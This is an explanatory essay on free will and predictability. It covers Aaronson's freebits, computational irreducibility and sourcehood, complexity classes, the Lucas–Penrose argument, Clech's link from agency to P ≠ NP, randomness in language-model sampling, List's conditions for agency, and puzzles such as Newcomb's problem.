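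Wolfram's favourite example, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. If its left neighbour is white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbour is black. If its left neighbour is black, the cell becomes black only when it and its right neighbour are both white. Starting from one black cell in a white row, the middle cell goes black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and so on in a sequence that looks random. He suspected that brains are also irreducible, and that this is why people seem free although their brains obey definite laws.

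Irreducibility limits how many steps Alice can skip, but she can still carry them out faster than Bob does. If Bob takes ten seconds to decide and her computer performs each step in a tenth of the time, she will have his answer after one second. Weather forecasters similarly have no formula for next Tuesday's weather, but their computers can run a model of the atmosphere faster than the atmosphere changes. Irreducibility is also too common to explain freedom, since a row of coloured cells can have it without being responsible for its patterns.

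### Whether a predictor must reproduce the person

In 2023 the physicists Marius Krumm and Markus Müller looked for a stronger property, which they called *computational sourcehood*. A process has this property if anyone who successfully predicts the process must use an almost exact representation of its relevant features, however long the prediction takes.

A program that adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time will print 5,050. Anyone can predict this without simulating the additions, by multiplying 100 by 101 and halving the result. If no formula like this exists for Bob, Alice can predict him accurately only by building what amounts to a second Bob.

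Krumm and Müller conjectured that many processes have computational sourcehood, but they did not find a fully satisfactory definition. A programmer can rewrite a program so that no line resembles the original but it behaves the same way, so a definition has to specify which changes preserve a program's structure. It also has to specify how accurate a prediction must be, since Aaronson's key-press program did better than chance without representing anyone's brain.

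Compatibilists can welcome computational sourcehood because it answers the common fear that an accurate forecast would show that Bob's reasons are irrelevant to what he does. If Alice can predict his choice only by reproducing his memories, values and reasoning, then they produce the choice, and different values would have led to a different forecast.

Computational sourcehood doesn't answer someone who thinks that determinism itself takes away freedom. Bob's program and everything that happens to him still follow from the distant past. Clech makes a similar point about decisions that take a lot of computation: "An expensive determination is still a determination." Bob also remains mechanistic in Aaronson's sense, because the definition allows a predictor to run an arbitrarily detailed simulation. Computational sourcehood implies that accurate prediction requires copying, but it doesn't rule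 out copying.

### Secret seeds

Computational limits make Bob harder to predict if Alice can only watch him, not scan him. Suppose he makes close decisions with a pseudorandom generator like the robot's, using a secret 256-bit seed. There are about 10^77 possible seeds. Alice can quickly check any one of them by comparing the generator's output with Bob's past choices, but trying them all would take far longer than the age of the universe.

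Computer scientists describe problems like this using two classes. *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that a deterministic computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. *NP* contains those whose proposed solutions it can check in polynomial time. If P and NP were equal, Alice would have a polynomial-time method for finding Bob's seed. If they differ and the generator is good, she may have no practical way to predict him by watching.

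So a deterministic agent can be unpredictable in practice without quantum physics. But a harmless scan would reveal the seed. Even without a scan, Alice could search all 10^77 seeds in the unlimited time that Aaronson's definition allows her. He therefore sets computational obstacles aside and focuses on information she cannot physically gather.

### What random bits add to computing power

Random bits might help Bob think better, even if they don't give him free will. *BPP* is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time using random bits, with at least a two-thirds chance of the right answer on every input. Repeating the calculation and taking the majority answer can make the chance of error as small as desired.

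For example, a computer can check whether two long algebraic formulas are equal by substituting random numbers for the variables and comparing the results. If the formulas differ and contain no powers above the hundredth, a test with numbers chosen from 1 to 10,000 will detect the difference at least 99 per cent of the time. The chance that three independent tests all miss it is at most one in a million.

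A pseudorandom generator might make the coin tosses unnecessary. Suppose a 20-bit seed produces bits that work as well in a particular calculation as real coin tosses. A computer can then remove the randomness by running the calculation with all 1,048,576 seeds and taking the majority answer. Researchers know how to build such a generator from a function that is hard enough for small circuits to compute. Doron, Zuckerman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Pseudorandomness Beating the Hybrid Argument for Insensitive Algorithms* that the time needed to remove randomness this way depends on the generator's speed and the length of its seed. If suitable hard functions exist, then P = BPP, which means that any problem solvable in polynomial time with random bits can also be solved in polynomial time without them.

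In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof by one of its models of the corresponding result for memory, L = BPL. *L* is the class of problems that a deterministic computer can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million symbols, that is enough to store a few positions, at about 20 bits each, but far too little to copy the input. *BPL* is the corresponding class for computers that can also toss coins. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), the best earlier deterministic method used memory proportional to (log n)^(3/2) ÷ √(log log n). For a million symbols, ignoring constants, that is 43, compared with 20 for the new method.

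The proof is relevant to prediction because it works by calculating the odds that a program will answer yes. A program with so little memory has a manageable number of possible states, and each coin toss moves it to one of two next states. The chance of eventually answering yes from any state is the average of the chances from the two states that can follow it. This gives one equation for each state, and the proof shows how to solve this large set of equations accurately enough in very little memory. Alice would use much the same method to calculate the odds for a program that orders tea by tossing coins.

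P = BPP itself still appears to be open. In his October post *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson noted that it was not among the hundreds of results OpenAI had released, and no proof seems to have appeared by early December. One difficulty is that a fast deterministic test of whether two formulas are equal would also prove limits on what circuits can compute. Valentine Kabanets and Russell Impagliazzo found this connection in 2004, and *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) gives a more precise version.

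Researchers have replaced randomised methods with deterministic ones for many individual problems. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes a recent deterministic method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The method takes time proportional to the size of the network, which previously only a randomised method could achieve.

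A proof of P = BPP would show that computers don't need randomness to solve yes-or-no problems efficiently, but it wouldn't make random events predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, a deterministic player whose opponent has read her program will lose every round. If she uses the decay of radium to choose evenly among the three moves, she will lose only a third of the rounds on average. The radium makes her moves unpredictable without letting her calculate anything new. Her opponent still knows the exact odds of each move, so she remains mechanistic.

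### Time loops

A loop in time would add much more computing power than random bits would. A message from the future creates the same difficulty as telling Bob what he will do, because he might act to make the message false. In 1991 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that contradictions are avoided because events in the loop have probabilities that stay the same each time around. For example, a machine might receive a bit from the future, flip it and send it back in time. A definite 0 or 1 would contradict itself, but a 50 per cent chance of each is consistent because flipping the bit leaves those probabilities unchanged.

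Aaronson and the computer scientist John Watrous later worked out what a computer could do if nature behaved like this. Suppose a long calculation will end in yes or no. The computer receives from the future a record of how far the calculation has got, along with a slot containing an answer. It carries out one more step and sends the updated record back in time. If the calculation has just finished, the computer writes the correct answer in the slot and resets the calculation to the beginning.

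For a calculation of three steps whose correct answer is yes, a record that began with the wrong answer would change like this:

```
step 1, no  --> step 2, no  --> step 3, no
                                    |
                                    v
                step 1, yes --> step 2, yes --> step 3, yes
                     ^                               |
                     |_______________________________|
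```

The records marked "no" never recur, so they can't be part of a consistent history. The only consistent odds give each of the three "yes" records a probability of one third. Whichever record arrives, the computer can read the right answer from the slot, even though it carries out only one step itself. The same method would work for a calculation with more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

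Aaronson and Watrous proved that computers with such loops, whether classical or quantum, could efficiently solve exactly the problems in *PSPACE*, which are those an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. They include every problem in NP, as well as problems such as deciding who wins certain board games under perfect play on boards of any size.

One reason to be suspicious of backward causation in general is that, if later events could influence earlier ones and the whole history had to be consistent, finding a consistent history might require solving extremely hard computational problems. Aaronson's two rules for freebits avoid this problem by ruling out causal loops, which leaves nothing to make consistent. A world with no backward causation avoids it just as well.

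### Gödel's theorem and the mind

An ordinary computer could still solve any PSPACE problem, given enough time. Penrose, whose theory of microtubules requires new physics, argues that human mathematicians can do things that no computer could. The philosopher J. R. Lucas had published a similar argument in 1961. Both arguments rely on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

Let F be a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F is consistent, it can't prove G, and so G is true. The Lucas–Penrose argument then runs:

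1. Suppose that F can prove everything a certain mathematician can prove.
2. The mathematician can see that F is consistent, because it contains only methods that she trusts.
3. She can therefore see that G is true.
4. But F cannot prove G.
5. So she can prove something that F can't, which contradicts the supposition.

Since F could be any program, the argument concludes that no program can match her.

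Most critics attack step 2. Aaronson says he is very confident that Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, and that standard set theory seems consistent. But he has no idea whether it stays consistent when set theorists add an axiom about certain extremely large infinities. He makes such judgements by trial and error, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a computer from doing the same. Turing gave essentially this reply in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence, where he saw no reason to require a machine to be infallible when people aren't.

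F can also prove that if F is consistent, then G is true. The mathematician adds only her confidence that F is consistent, which could be misplaced. If F described her, it might be a program of many billions of lines that she couldn't recognise as her own, let alone check for contradictions.

People face the same kind of trap. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everybody except Lucas can assert it without contradicting themselves, but this doesn't show they can think in a way he can't. They can assert it because they aren't Lucas, and Alice has the same advantage of being someone else when she predicts Bob.

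At the 2016 meeting, Penrose argued from evolution instead. He said that natural selection could not have given people an algorithm for discovering mathematical truths, because such an algorithm would not have helped our ancestors escape predators. He concluded that selection must have given people a general capacity for understanding, which he thinks no algorithm can provide. Aaronson replied that arguments about what couldn't have evolved have a poor record in biology.

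The last step of Penrose's argument seems weaker still, since he needs a separate reason to think that a general capacity can't be algorithmic. The October 2026 results count against him here. According to Aaronson, OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems and it solved roughly a tenth of them, using around three hours of computing per problem. This shows that a computer can do much of what mathematicians had thought of as understanding, though it doesn't refute the argument from Gödel, because every such program still has a Gödel sentence that it can't prove.

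Even if the brain contained a device that could solve the halting problem, that would not establish freedom. Aaronson remarks that such a device seems just as robotic as an ordinary computer. Bob's behavior also need not be unpredictable, because Alice might build such a device too and use it to predict him.

### From agency to P ≠ NP

Jérôme Clech, a colonel in the French Air and Space Force, reasons in the opposite direction, from an assumption about agents to a conclusion about computers. Clech (2026), in *Computational Free Will as Global Selection*, defines "computational free will" for an endless family of recorded choices, by six conditions:

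| Condition | What it requires of Bob's choices |
|---|---|
| Prior determinations | A record of the situation limits what he can do |
| Plurality | At least two options remain |
| Coherence | Each option fits all the limits |
| Singularisation | He does exactly one of them |
| Traceability | Afterwards, a short certificate shows which one, and a fixed program can check it quickly |
| Non-anticipability | No polynomial-time program can work out beforehand what he will do in every case |

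Clech proves that if any family of choices meets these conditions, then P ≠ NP. If P = NP, Alice could find Bob's certificate one bit at a time before he acts. She would ask whether any valid certificate starts with 0, write 0 if so and 1 if not, then move to the next bit. Each question is in NP, so she could answer it in polynomial time, and a certificate of 1,000 bits would take 1,000 questions. The finished certificate would reveal his choice, which would violate non-anticipability.

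The proof is valid, but the claim that prediction is hard comes entirely from non-anticipability, which Clech acknowledges is "a strong computational premise". A man who always orders the first drink on the menu and keeps a suitable receipt can meet the other five conditions, yet nothing about P and NP follows from his case. The proof also needs traceability, which turns predicting an agent into a search for something that a computer can check quickly.

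Clech's later paper, *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, tries to derive that premise from a theory of free action. In this theory, nothing determines a free act beforehand, and the act itself is the first event to single out one option. Suppose a fast algorithm could predict Bob's choice. Somebody could run it next to him and record the result before he acts, without showing him, as with Alice's sealed envelope. His act would then no longer be the first event to single out his choice. But a device that has no effect on Bob surely can't change whether he is free, so Clech concludes that no such algorithm exists.

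This version refers to polynomial time because of a further assumption, the *effective deployment principle*, which says that somebody could in principle run any polynomial-time algorithm alongside the agent and finish before the agent acts. Real machines can't run every such algorithm that fast. An algorithm that takes n^100 steps is polynomial, but it would need 10^300 steps for an input of length 1,000. Clech acknowledges that the principle ignores such physical limits.

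Nothing about agency explains why the principle should apply only to polynomial-time algorithms. If it covered slower algorithms too, no agent could meet all of Clech's conditions. Alice could check every possible certificate before Bob acts, and only those for the choice he is going to make would pass. This might take exponential time, but it would always work. The conclusion that P ≠ NP therefore depends on assuming that an agent can be free if a hidden exponential-time predictor of its choices exists in principle, but not if a hidden polynomial-time one does.

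The certificates must also meet a stricter condition than ordinary receipts do. Suppose the café issues a digitally signed receipt for tea. A valid signature for coffee also exists as a string of bits, although nobody has produced it. Clech needs a checking program, fixed before Bob acts, that would reject every possible certificate for coffee. It would then already be a mathematical fact that only tea could be certified, even though nothing in the world had yet determined Bob's choice. Clech recognises that ordinary records and signatures don't guarantee this, and doesn't claim that any human decisions meet the condition.

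P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, according to the Computational Complexity blog's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP, in November, but the blog explains that this doesn't settle the original question. Aaronson puts the probability that P ≠ NP at 96 per cent. If P and NP were equal, Clech's theorem would imply that nobody has computational free will as he defines it. It is hard to believe that finding a fast method for drawing up timetables could show that Bob's choices had never been free, which suggests that the definition does not capture what people mean by freedom.

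## Whether an unpredictable input would make a computer free

The limits on calculation don't stop Alice from predicting a program whose memory she can read. To stop her, someone would have to connect the program to a signal whose odds she can't discover. Aaronson imagines doing this to an ordinary computer, and thinks the case raises the most serious objection aimed specifically at freebits.

### The gerbil in the box

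Suppose a deterministic computer on one side of a room runs a program that easily passes the Turing test. Many people have corresponded with it at length over the internet, and none suspected that it was a machine. On the other side of the room, a gerbil runs around in a box, and sensors send a record of its movements to the computer. The program reasons its way to most decisions, but when two options seem about equally good, it sometimes uses the gerbil's movements to break the tie, as an indecisive person might toss a coin. Suppose also that the gerbil's brain amplifies freebits, so that nobody can work out the odds of its movements.

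The computer and gerbil together are intelligent and unpredictable in the Knightian sense. If those two qualities give human beings a capacity for freedom, the computer seems to have it too. But it would lose this capacity when someone unplugged the gerbil, because anyone with a copy of the program could then work out its replies. A quantum random-number generator wouldn't restore the capacity, because the probabilities of its outputs are known. The computer's freedom would therefore depend on a "magic amulet", a gerbil that understands nothing about the conversations.

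This seems absurd, and the same reasoning applies to people. The freebit picture in effect moves the gerbil from a box across the room into the synapses. The gerbil still only scurries around, and it is hard to see why being closer to where the thinking happens should let it make a person free.

### Noise that nobody can unplug

Aaronson replies that the computer and the gerbil are separable. An engineer can unplug the gerbil and attach a different one, and the computer will still run the same program. He therefore counts the gerbil as part of the computer's surroundings, like the questions people send it. This fits his formal definition of a predictor, which receives as many of the system's inputs as possible. A predictor that receives the gerbil's signals can run its own copy of the program and forecast every reply.

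A brain may not have a separate source of noise that could be unplugged. Suppose tiny robots record how strongly each neuron in a woman's brain affects the others, then build a second brain from their records. They might have missed something smaller that matters to her thinking, so they measure again in finer detail. If they keep going, they eventually reach quantum states, which they can't measure without changing. If her thinking depends on those states, nobody can replace her source of noise with another and be sure of leaving her mind intact.

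Aaronson admits this is far from conclusive. The smallest features that matter to thought may be many orders of magnitude larger than the scale at which the no-cloning theorem becomes relevant. If so, the robots could copy everything important and disturb only replaceable noise.

He puts the question in terms of a *digital abstraction layer*, a set of large-scale variables in the brain that meets three conditions:

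1. The variables contain everything relevant to memory and thought.
2. A classical digital computation can model them accurately.
3. Smaller, quantum-scale events affect them at most as random noise with definite probabilities.

Engineers deliberately give computers a layer that lets programs ignore what individual electrons do. For example, a memory cell counts as holding a 1 across a range of voltages. If neuroscientists found such a layer in the brain, a harmless scan could in principle give the odds of everything a person does, and the freebit picture would be wrong. Failing to find one would be harder to interpret, because the search could fail for several reasons.

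| What thought turns out to depend on | What a predictor could do |
|---|---|
| Classical details smaller than synapses | Use a finer scan |
| Quantities that vary smoothly, not in digital steps | Approximate them closely |
| Quantum states with known odds | Give the odds, but not copy the brain exactly |
| Freebits | Neither copy the brain exactly nor give the odds |

Only the last case would give people Knightian freedom.

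### Whether inseparable noise adds control

An engineer could make the gerbil impossible to remove by having the program store its memories in a code that changes with the animal's every movement. The program would then lose all its memories if the signal stopped, and nobody could swap the gerbil for another without wrecking the program's mind. But the program would still weigh reasons as it did before, and the gerbil would still settle the ties, so the change would make the program harder to copy without giving it any more control over what it does.

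A random choice may in some sense be more a person's own if the source of the randomness can't be separated from her. If a woman tosses a coin to decide what to drink, she can attribute the choice to the coin. If the choice depends on noise in her own neurons, it is harder to attribute it to anything other than her. However, a patient's tremor also comes from her own nervous system, and she doesn't control it.

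In the LessWrong thread *Scott Aaronson on free will*, a commenter called torekp summed up this objection as "Prediction isn't control". Suppose someone is deciding whether to eat a berry and realises that it is deadly. She has the most control if this realisation guarantees that she will leave the berry alone, and almost as much if it makes her 99.99 per cent certain to do so. If nobody could say how likely she was to eat it, she would have less control. A defender of freebits can answer that they make a difference only when a person's reasons are evenly balanced. Freebits would then not lead her to eat the berry, but they would act only where she has no reason to prefer either result, which brings back the luck objection.

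Aaronson wants freebits to be more than a "glorified random-number generator", but he denies that they act as a little person inside the head who makes the real decisions. If they did, he says, our skulls might as well be empty except for antennae that pick up signals from the Big Bang. In his view the brain still makes its own choices, and freebits are one physical ingredient among many, no more a person's essence than myelin, the coating that speeds up signals between neurons. He concedes that this view is strange but sees nothing illogical in it. He is right about the logic, but the comparison with myelin is unhelpful because myelin makes the brain better at thinking, whereas a freebit's only special contribution is to stop outsiders from calculating the odds of a person's choices.

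In the comments on Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy tested the importance of unknown quantum states with a thought experiment. An evil scientist kidnaps a baby, replaces the unknown quantum state in her brain with one he has prepared, and returns her. He keeps a record of the state, and she grows up to live a normal life. Kosoy asked whether the woman is conscious, and whether she would become conscious if an explosion destroyed the record.

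The same story applies to freedom. While the record exists, a predictor could read it and calculate the odds of her choices. After the explosion, a newly arrived predictor could not learn the state, so she might now count as free under Aaronson's formal definition, even though nothing in her head had changed.

A mind that runs on a computer wouldn't notice if it were given freebits. In a LessWrong thread, Wei Dai imagined making two copies of such a mind and adding freebits to one, then asked whether the copies could tell which of them had the freebits. Aaronson answered that introspection could never reveal this. A difference that nobody feels may still matter, as when someone manipulates people without their noticing. But manipulation changes what people do and whose purposes they serve, and it is hard to name anything similar that freebits would change.

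### Where chance enters a language model

Kosoy also argued that people compute their decisions from their memories and desires, and that something whose decisions came from arbitrary quantum information would not be an agent in any meaningful sense. Aaronson replied that there are often good reasons for more than one course of action. He compared this to ChatGPT's selection between two next tokens that each have a probability above 30 per cent. He speculated that deciding might even create a disposition that wasn't there before.

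The comparison is useful because engineers know exactly where chance enters a language model. The model's *weights* are billions of numbers set during training, and they stay fixed while it answers questions. The program combines them with the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. This calculation needs no randomness. In a separate step, called *sampling*, the program uses a random number to pick one token. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

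Suppose the text so far is "She sat down in the café and ordered", and the model gives four possible next tokens. The sampling step divides the range from 0 to 1 among them:

| Next token | Probability | Random numbers that select it |
|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.45 | 0 to 0.45 |
| coffee | 0.35 | 0.45 to 0.80 |
| cocoa | 0.15 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| soup | 0.05 | 0.95 to 1 |

If the random number is 0.62, the model writes "coffee". The number might come from a seeded pseudorandom generator or from a quantum device. Both spread their numbers evenly between 0 and 1, so 35 per cent fall in the range for "coffee". In a thousand runs, the model will write "coffee" about 350 times, give or take 15. The source of the numbers does not affect the weights or the four probabilities.

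In 2022, while working at OpenAI, Aaronson designed a practical use for this kind of substitution, which he describes in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*. A pseudorandom function with a secret key can steer the model's sampling. The text looks normal to ordinary users, but anyone with the key can detect a hidden signal that a machine wrote it. It would be odd to say that the model became less free when an engineer switched this signal on.

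If the gerbil had freebits, nobody could know how its numbers were distributed. Suppose the share below 0.5 could be anything from 30 to 70 per cent, and the numbers are spread evenly within each half of the range. Tea takes up nine-tenths of the lower half, so its probability could be anything from 0.27 to 0.63. This makes the model unpredictable in the Knightian sense. But the probability of 0.45 came from everything the model had learned, so the gerbil makes the model's choices follow that learning less closely.

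The engineer could easily remove the effect by adding a fresh quantum random number to each of the gerbil's numbers and keeping only the part after the decimal point. The results would then be spread evenly whatever the gerbil does, so the probability of tea would go back to 0.45. Ordinary noise in a brain might hide the influence of freebits in a similar way.

### Freedom without unpredictability

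The gerbil matters only if being predictable threatens freedom, and many compatibilists think it doesn't. Aaronson divides compatibilism into two kinds. *Strong compatibilism* holds that a person can have free will even if a real machine predicts all their choices as accurately as physics allows, and they can check its predictions afterwards. *Weak compatibilism* holds only that a person can have free will in a world governed by impersonal laws, and leaves open whether they could keep it if someone could build such a machine. Aaronson accepts the weak version and rejects the strong one.

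Daniel Dennett's work supports the strong version. He argued that the free will worth wanting is the ordinary ability to act flexibly and for reasons, which requires no power to escape the laws of nature. One of his examples is Martin Luther, who refused to renounce his criticism of the Roman Catholic Church and supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other". Anyone who knew Luther well could have predicted this refusal, but Dennett still considered it free because Luther was its author.

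The science writer George Musser gives a more everyday example in Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones*. In his "Toddler Test", someone asks a toddler any question and the toddler says no. The answers are completely predictable, yet toddlers play this game to exercise their free will. Musser thinks that freedom and determinism belong to different levels of reality. A single particle isn't hot, wet, alive or free, but a large collection of particles can be all of these.

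The example shows that a predictable answer can be free, which Aaronson already accepts. He is concerned about a machine that could predict everything the toddler will ever do. Musser points out that nobody knows when the toddler will stop playing, but the machine would predict that too, or at least calculate the odds.

Aaronson regards Knightian unpredictability as necessary for free will but not sufficient. He compares it to intelligent behaviour, which some people consider necessary for consciousness but not proof of it. If an outsider could completely predict a system in practice, he asks, why not admit that we fully understand "what makes this system tick"? He also argues that a perfect predictor of a person would respond to every situation just as that person would. It would be a second copy of the person, and he sees no basis for calling one real and the other a mere model.

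Neither argument shows that free will requires unpredictability. Someone who fully understands how a woman decides need not conclude that she isn't deciding, just as a cardiologist who fully understands a heart doesn't conclude that it isn't pumping. If the predictor is a second copy of her, as with computational sourcehood, a strong compatibilist can welcome it because it relies on her own reasons.

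A better practical reason to fear the machine is that a salesman who owned it could test ten thousand pitches on it overnight and use one that it predicted would make her say yes. Prediction can make control much easier, although the two are different. The threat to her freedom would come from the salesman's use of the machine, and protecting her from him wouldn't require freebits. Ordinary quantum chance would be enough if it kept her probability of saying yes at 50 per cent whatever he said, because he would then gain nothing by testing his pitches.

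### Possibilities at the level of the agent

Dennett sometimes argued that a free person doesn't need to have been able to do anything else. The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, disagrees. On his reading, Luther could have given in, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. List proposes three conditions for free will in people and machines alike:

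- **Intentional agency:** the system pursues goals and acts on something like beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. Without the intention it would not have acted, and with the same intention in similar circumstances it would act the same way.

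A deterministic program seems to fail the second condition, because its complete state at any moment allows only one next step. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. For example, when a language model chooses a drink with a pseudorandom generator, the computer's full memory state, including the seed, may allow only "coffee". But many memory states fit the description "an assistant that knows the menu and wants to suggest something warm", and some of them lead to tea while others lead to coffee. At that level, both drinks are possible. List thinks this is the right level for questions about free will, because when we explain an agent's actions by its goals, we already assume that it has options. An economist who explains why a shopper bought one thing assumes that the shopper could have bought another.

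None of these conditions involves unpredictability. List dislikes alcohol and always orders a soft drink, so his friends can predict his order, but he still chooses it. Connecting a gerbil to a program would not help the program meet any of the conditions. If the gerbil broke more than a few ties between options, it would weaken the program's causal control.

List would attribute free will to a system only if it is clearly better explained as an agent. He excludes thermostats and simple chess computers, because a mechanical description explains them just as well as one that mentions choices. He doesn't try to show that any current AI system has free will.

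An incompatibilist will object that these alternatives appear only because the description leaves out details. A description that omits which side of a covered coin is up allows both heads and tails, but the coin has no choice about it. List can answer that nobody needs to treat a coin as an agent to explain it. That answer justifies talking about a person's options, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to know whether the person could have acted differently given the exact state she was in.

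List's test also seems to depend on how good other people are at explaining things. He suggests that a very complex AI system might pass because a mechanical explanation of it would be infeasible in practice. Aaronson's predictor might make it feasible to explain even human beings mechanically. But List treats a good explanation as evidence that a system has a capacity, not as what gives it the capacity. Someone with a perfect predictor would still have to mention a woman's tastes to explain why she ordered tea rather than coffee.

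### What an agent has to copy

If free will depends on having goals and comparing options, it matters which physical systems can do both. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, define an agent as something that can build a model of the world, use it to predict the results of different actions, and reliably carry out the best one.

In their example, a commuter can walk to campus or take the bus. She values the exercise from walking at +5 and getting wet at −10, so walking is worth −5 in the rain and +5 if it stays dry. If the chance of rain is 80 per cent, the expected value of walking is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. She then works out the expected value of taking the bus and chooses the option with the higher value.

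A person comparing walking with taking the bus has to use the same information twice, once to imagine each. An ordinary computer can read a weather forecast from its memory any number of times, and each reading makes a copy. A purely quantum system, one with no decoherence or collapse, can't copy an unknown state. It could move a qubit from its surroundings into its memory, but the qubit would then no longer be in the surroundings to act on.

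Adlam and colleagues prove that a purely quantum agent would fail even with an unlimited supply of identical qubits. Suppose its goal is to get 0 from a qubit, which it can either leave alone or flip. It tries each action on a spare qubit, then applies whichever worked better to a third. This always succeeds if the qubits are all definitely 0 or all definitely 1. But if each is in a superposition with a 75 per cent chance of giving 0, the best action is to leave the third qubit alone, which keeps the chance at 75 per cent. The trial results are also superpositions, so the agent performs a mixture of the two actions instead. In one circuit they analysed, this lowered the chance of getting 0 to 62.5 per cent, so the agent would have done better to leave the qubit alone without deliberating.

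Imperfect copies don't help much. If the agent makes ten copies of one unknown qubit, each passes a test for the original state only 70 per cent of the time. This rate falls towards two-thirds as the number of copies grows. A randomly chosen state would pass half the time.

The difficulty disappears if the agent knows in advance that its surroundings will always be in one of a fixed set of distinguishable states, such as 0 and 1. Decoherence provides such a set for large objects. Adlam and colleagues conclude that agency needs classical resources, above all information that the agent can reliably copy. Their argument applies whether or not the world is deterministic. It doesn't cover things like thermostats, which are agents only in a looser sense because they follow a fixed rule without comparing options.

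The team presents this as a challenge to Kane, who holds that many small random events influence a choice while the person is still struggling with it. If she is in a superposition of intending to help and intending to walk on, it is unclear how she could consider a third option, since that would require a new model of the situation. Kane could avoid the problem by treating the competing networks as classical systems that tiny quantum events slightly influence.

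Freebits could work in the same way, and Aaronson believes that the brain's large-scale computation is classical. But this makes the gerbil objection harder to answer. The parts of a woman's brain that model the world and compare her options must hold information in a form that the brain can copy, and a good enough scanner could copy it too. Any freebits would have to influence those parts from outside, as the gerbil influences the computer. It might be impossible to remove the freebits without damaging her brain, but they would still only influence a process that can compare her options without them.

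## Minds that can be copied, rewound or put in superposition

Aaronson counts a perfect predictor of a person as a second copy of that person, because it would reach the same decisions for the same reasons. If someone used a scanner to copy the parts of a woman's brain that compare her options, they could run the copy on a computer and ask it about a job offer. The copy would remember how much she hated commuting and say no. The next day, she would remember the same thing and say no too.

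The predictor could still work differently from the person. A table listing her response to every possible series of sights and sounds would predict her without weighing any reasons. But if she received one yes-or-no signal a second for five minutes, the table would need 2^300 entries, or about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any perfect predictor that someone could build would have to work out her answers, probably by reproducing much of her reasoning.

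### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle about such a predictor, and the philosopher Robert Nozick made it famous. A woman is given two closed boxes. She may open only the first or both, and she keeps whatever she finds. The second box always contains $1,000. A predictor with a detailed model of her brain has already filled the first box according to its forecast of her choice. It has played this game hundreds of times and has never been wrong.

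| Her choice | Forecast: first box only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| First box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the forecast was, she gets $1,000 more by opening both boxes. Yet everyone who opened only the first box left with $1,000,000, and everyone who opened both left with $1,000. If the predictor is right with probability p, people who open one box get $1,000,000 × p on average, and people who open both get $1,000,000 × (1 − p) + $1,000, so those who open one box do better on average whenever p is above 50.05 per cent. Defenders of opening both boxes reply that these averages show only which kind of person gets rich, since her choice can't change what is already in the box.

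Aaronson would open one box. He points out that the woman choosing could base her choice on anything, such as whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an even number of letters, so he thinks a reliable predictor would have to run a copy of her. She then can't tell whether she is the original or the copy. If she is the copy, her choice has an ordinary causal effect on what goes into the first box, and nothing has to travel backwards in time.

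This explanation works only for predictors that run copies. Few people would choose by counting letters, and a friend who had for years heard the woman defend opening one box could predict her well without simulating her. The explanation also requires the copy to care about money that only the original will receive.

Some decision theorists recommend opening one box without asking which of the two she is. In *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent chooses the rule that would give the best overall results if every copy of the agent followed it. With a perfect predictor, opening one box earns $1,000,000 and opening both earns $1,000. The theory treats copies as an ordinary part of the problem, so it doesn't require copying to be impossible.

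### The copied patient

Another of Aaronson's puzzles, adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is about what a copy should believe. An experimenter anaesthetises a woman in a white, windowless room and tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, she wakes up in that room. If it lands heads, the experimenter copies her, so that a thousand identical patients wake up in identical rooms. A patient who wakes up knowing all this has to decide how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

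She might put the probability of heads at 1/2, because the coin was fair, or at 1000/1001, because heads leads to a thousand patients in her position and tails to only one.

Now suppose that after heads the experimenter paints 999 of the thousand rooms blue, and the patient wakes up in a white one. The white walls are strong evidence for tails, since she was certain to see them after tails but had only a one in a thousand chance after heads. Bayes' rule lowers her probability of heads to 1/1001 if she started with 1/2, and to 1/2 if she started with 1000/1001.

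| Her rule | Chance of heads, all rooms white | Chance of heads, 999 rooms blue and hers white |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the number of copies | 1/2 | 1/1001 |
| Count the copies | 1000/1001 | 1/2 |

Many people want to say 1/2 both times, but neither rule allows it.

The patients can use decision theory to choose their bets. Suppose each can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed heads. If they want the largest total winnings, a ticket costing q pounds gains them 1,000 × (1 − q) pounds after heads and loses them q pounds after tails, so they should pay up to 1000/1001 of a pound. If they want the largest average per patient, they should pay no more than 50p. In the version with blue rooms, if only patients in white rooms can buy tickets, the limits are 50p for the total and about 0.1p for the average. These prices match all four entries in the table, so the patients can bet consistently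 once they know whether they care about total or average winnings.

Aaronson considers a cruder reply, that a copied agent will bet however its code makes it bet. He objects that this gives up on science as a way for agents to predict their own experiences. Updateless decision theory does better, because it specifies which code would bet well. But a patient still can't use it to work out which colour to expect when she opens her eyes. Its defenders can answer that the coin, the rooms and the number of patients are the only facts, so there is nothing else to predict.

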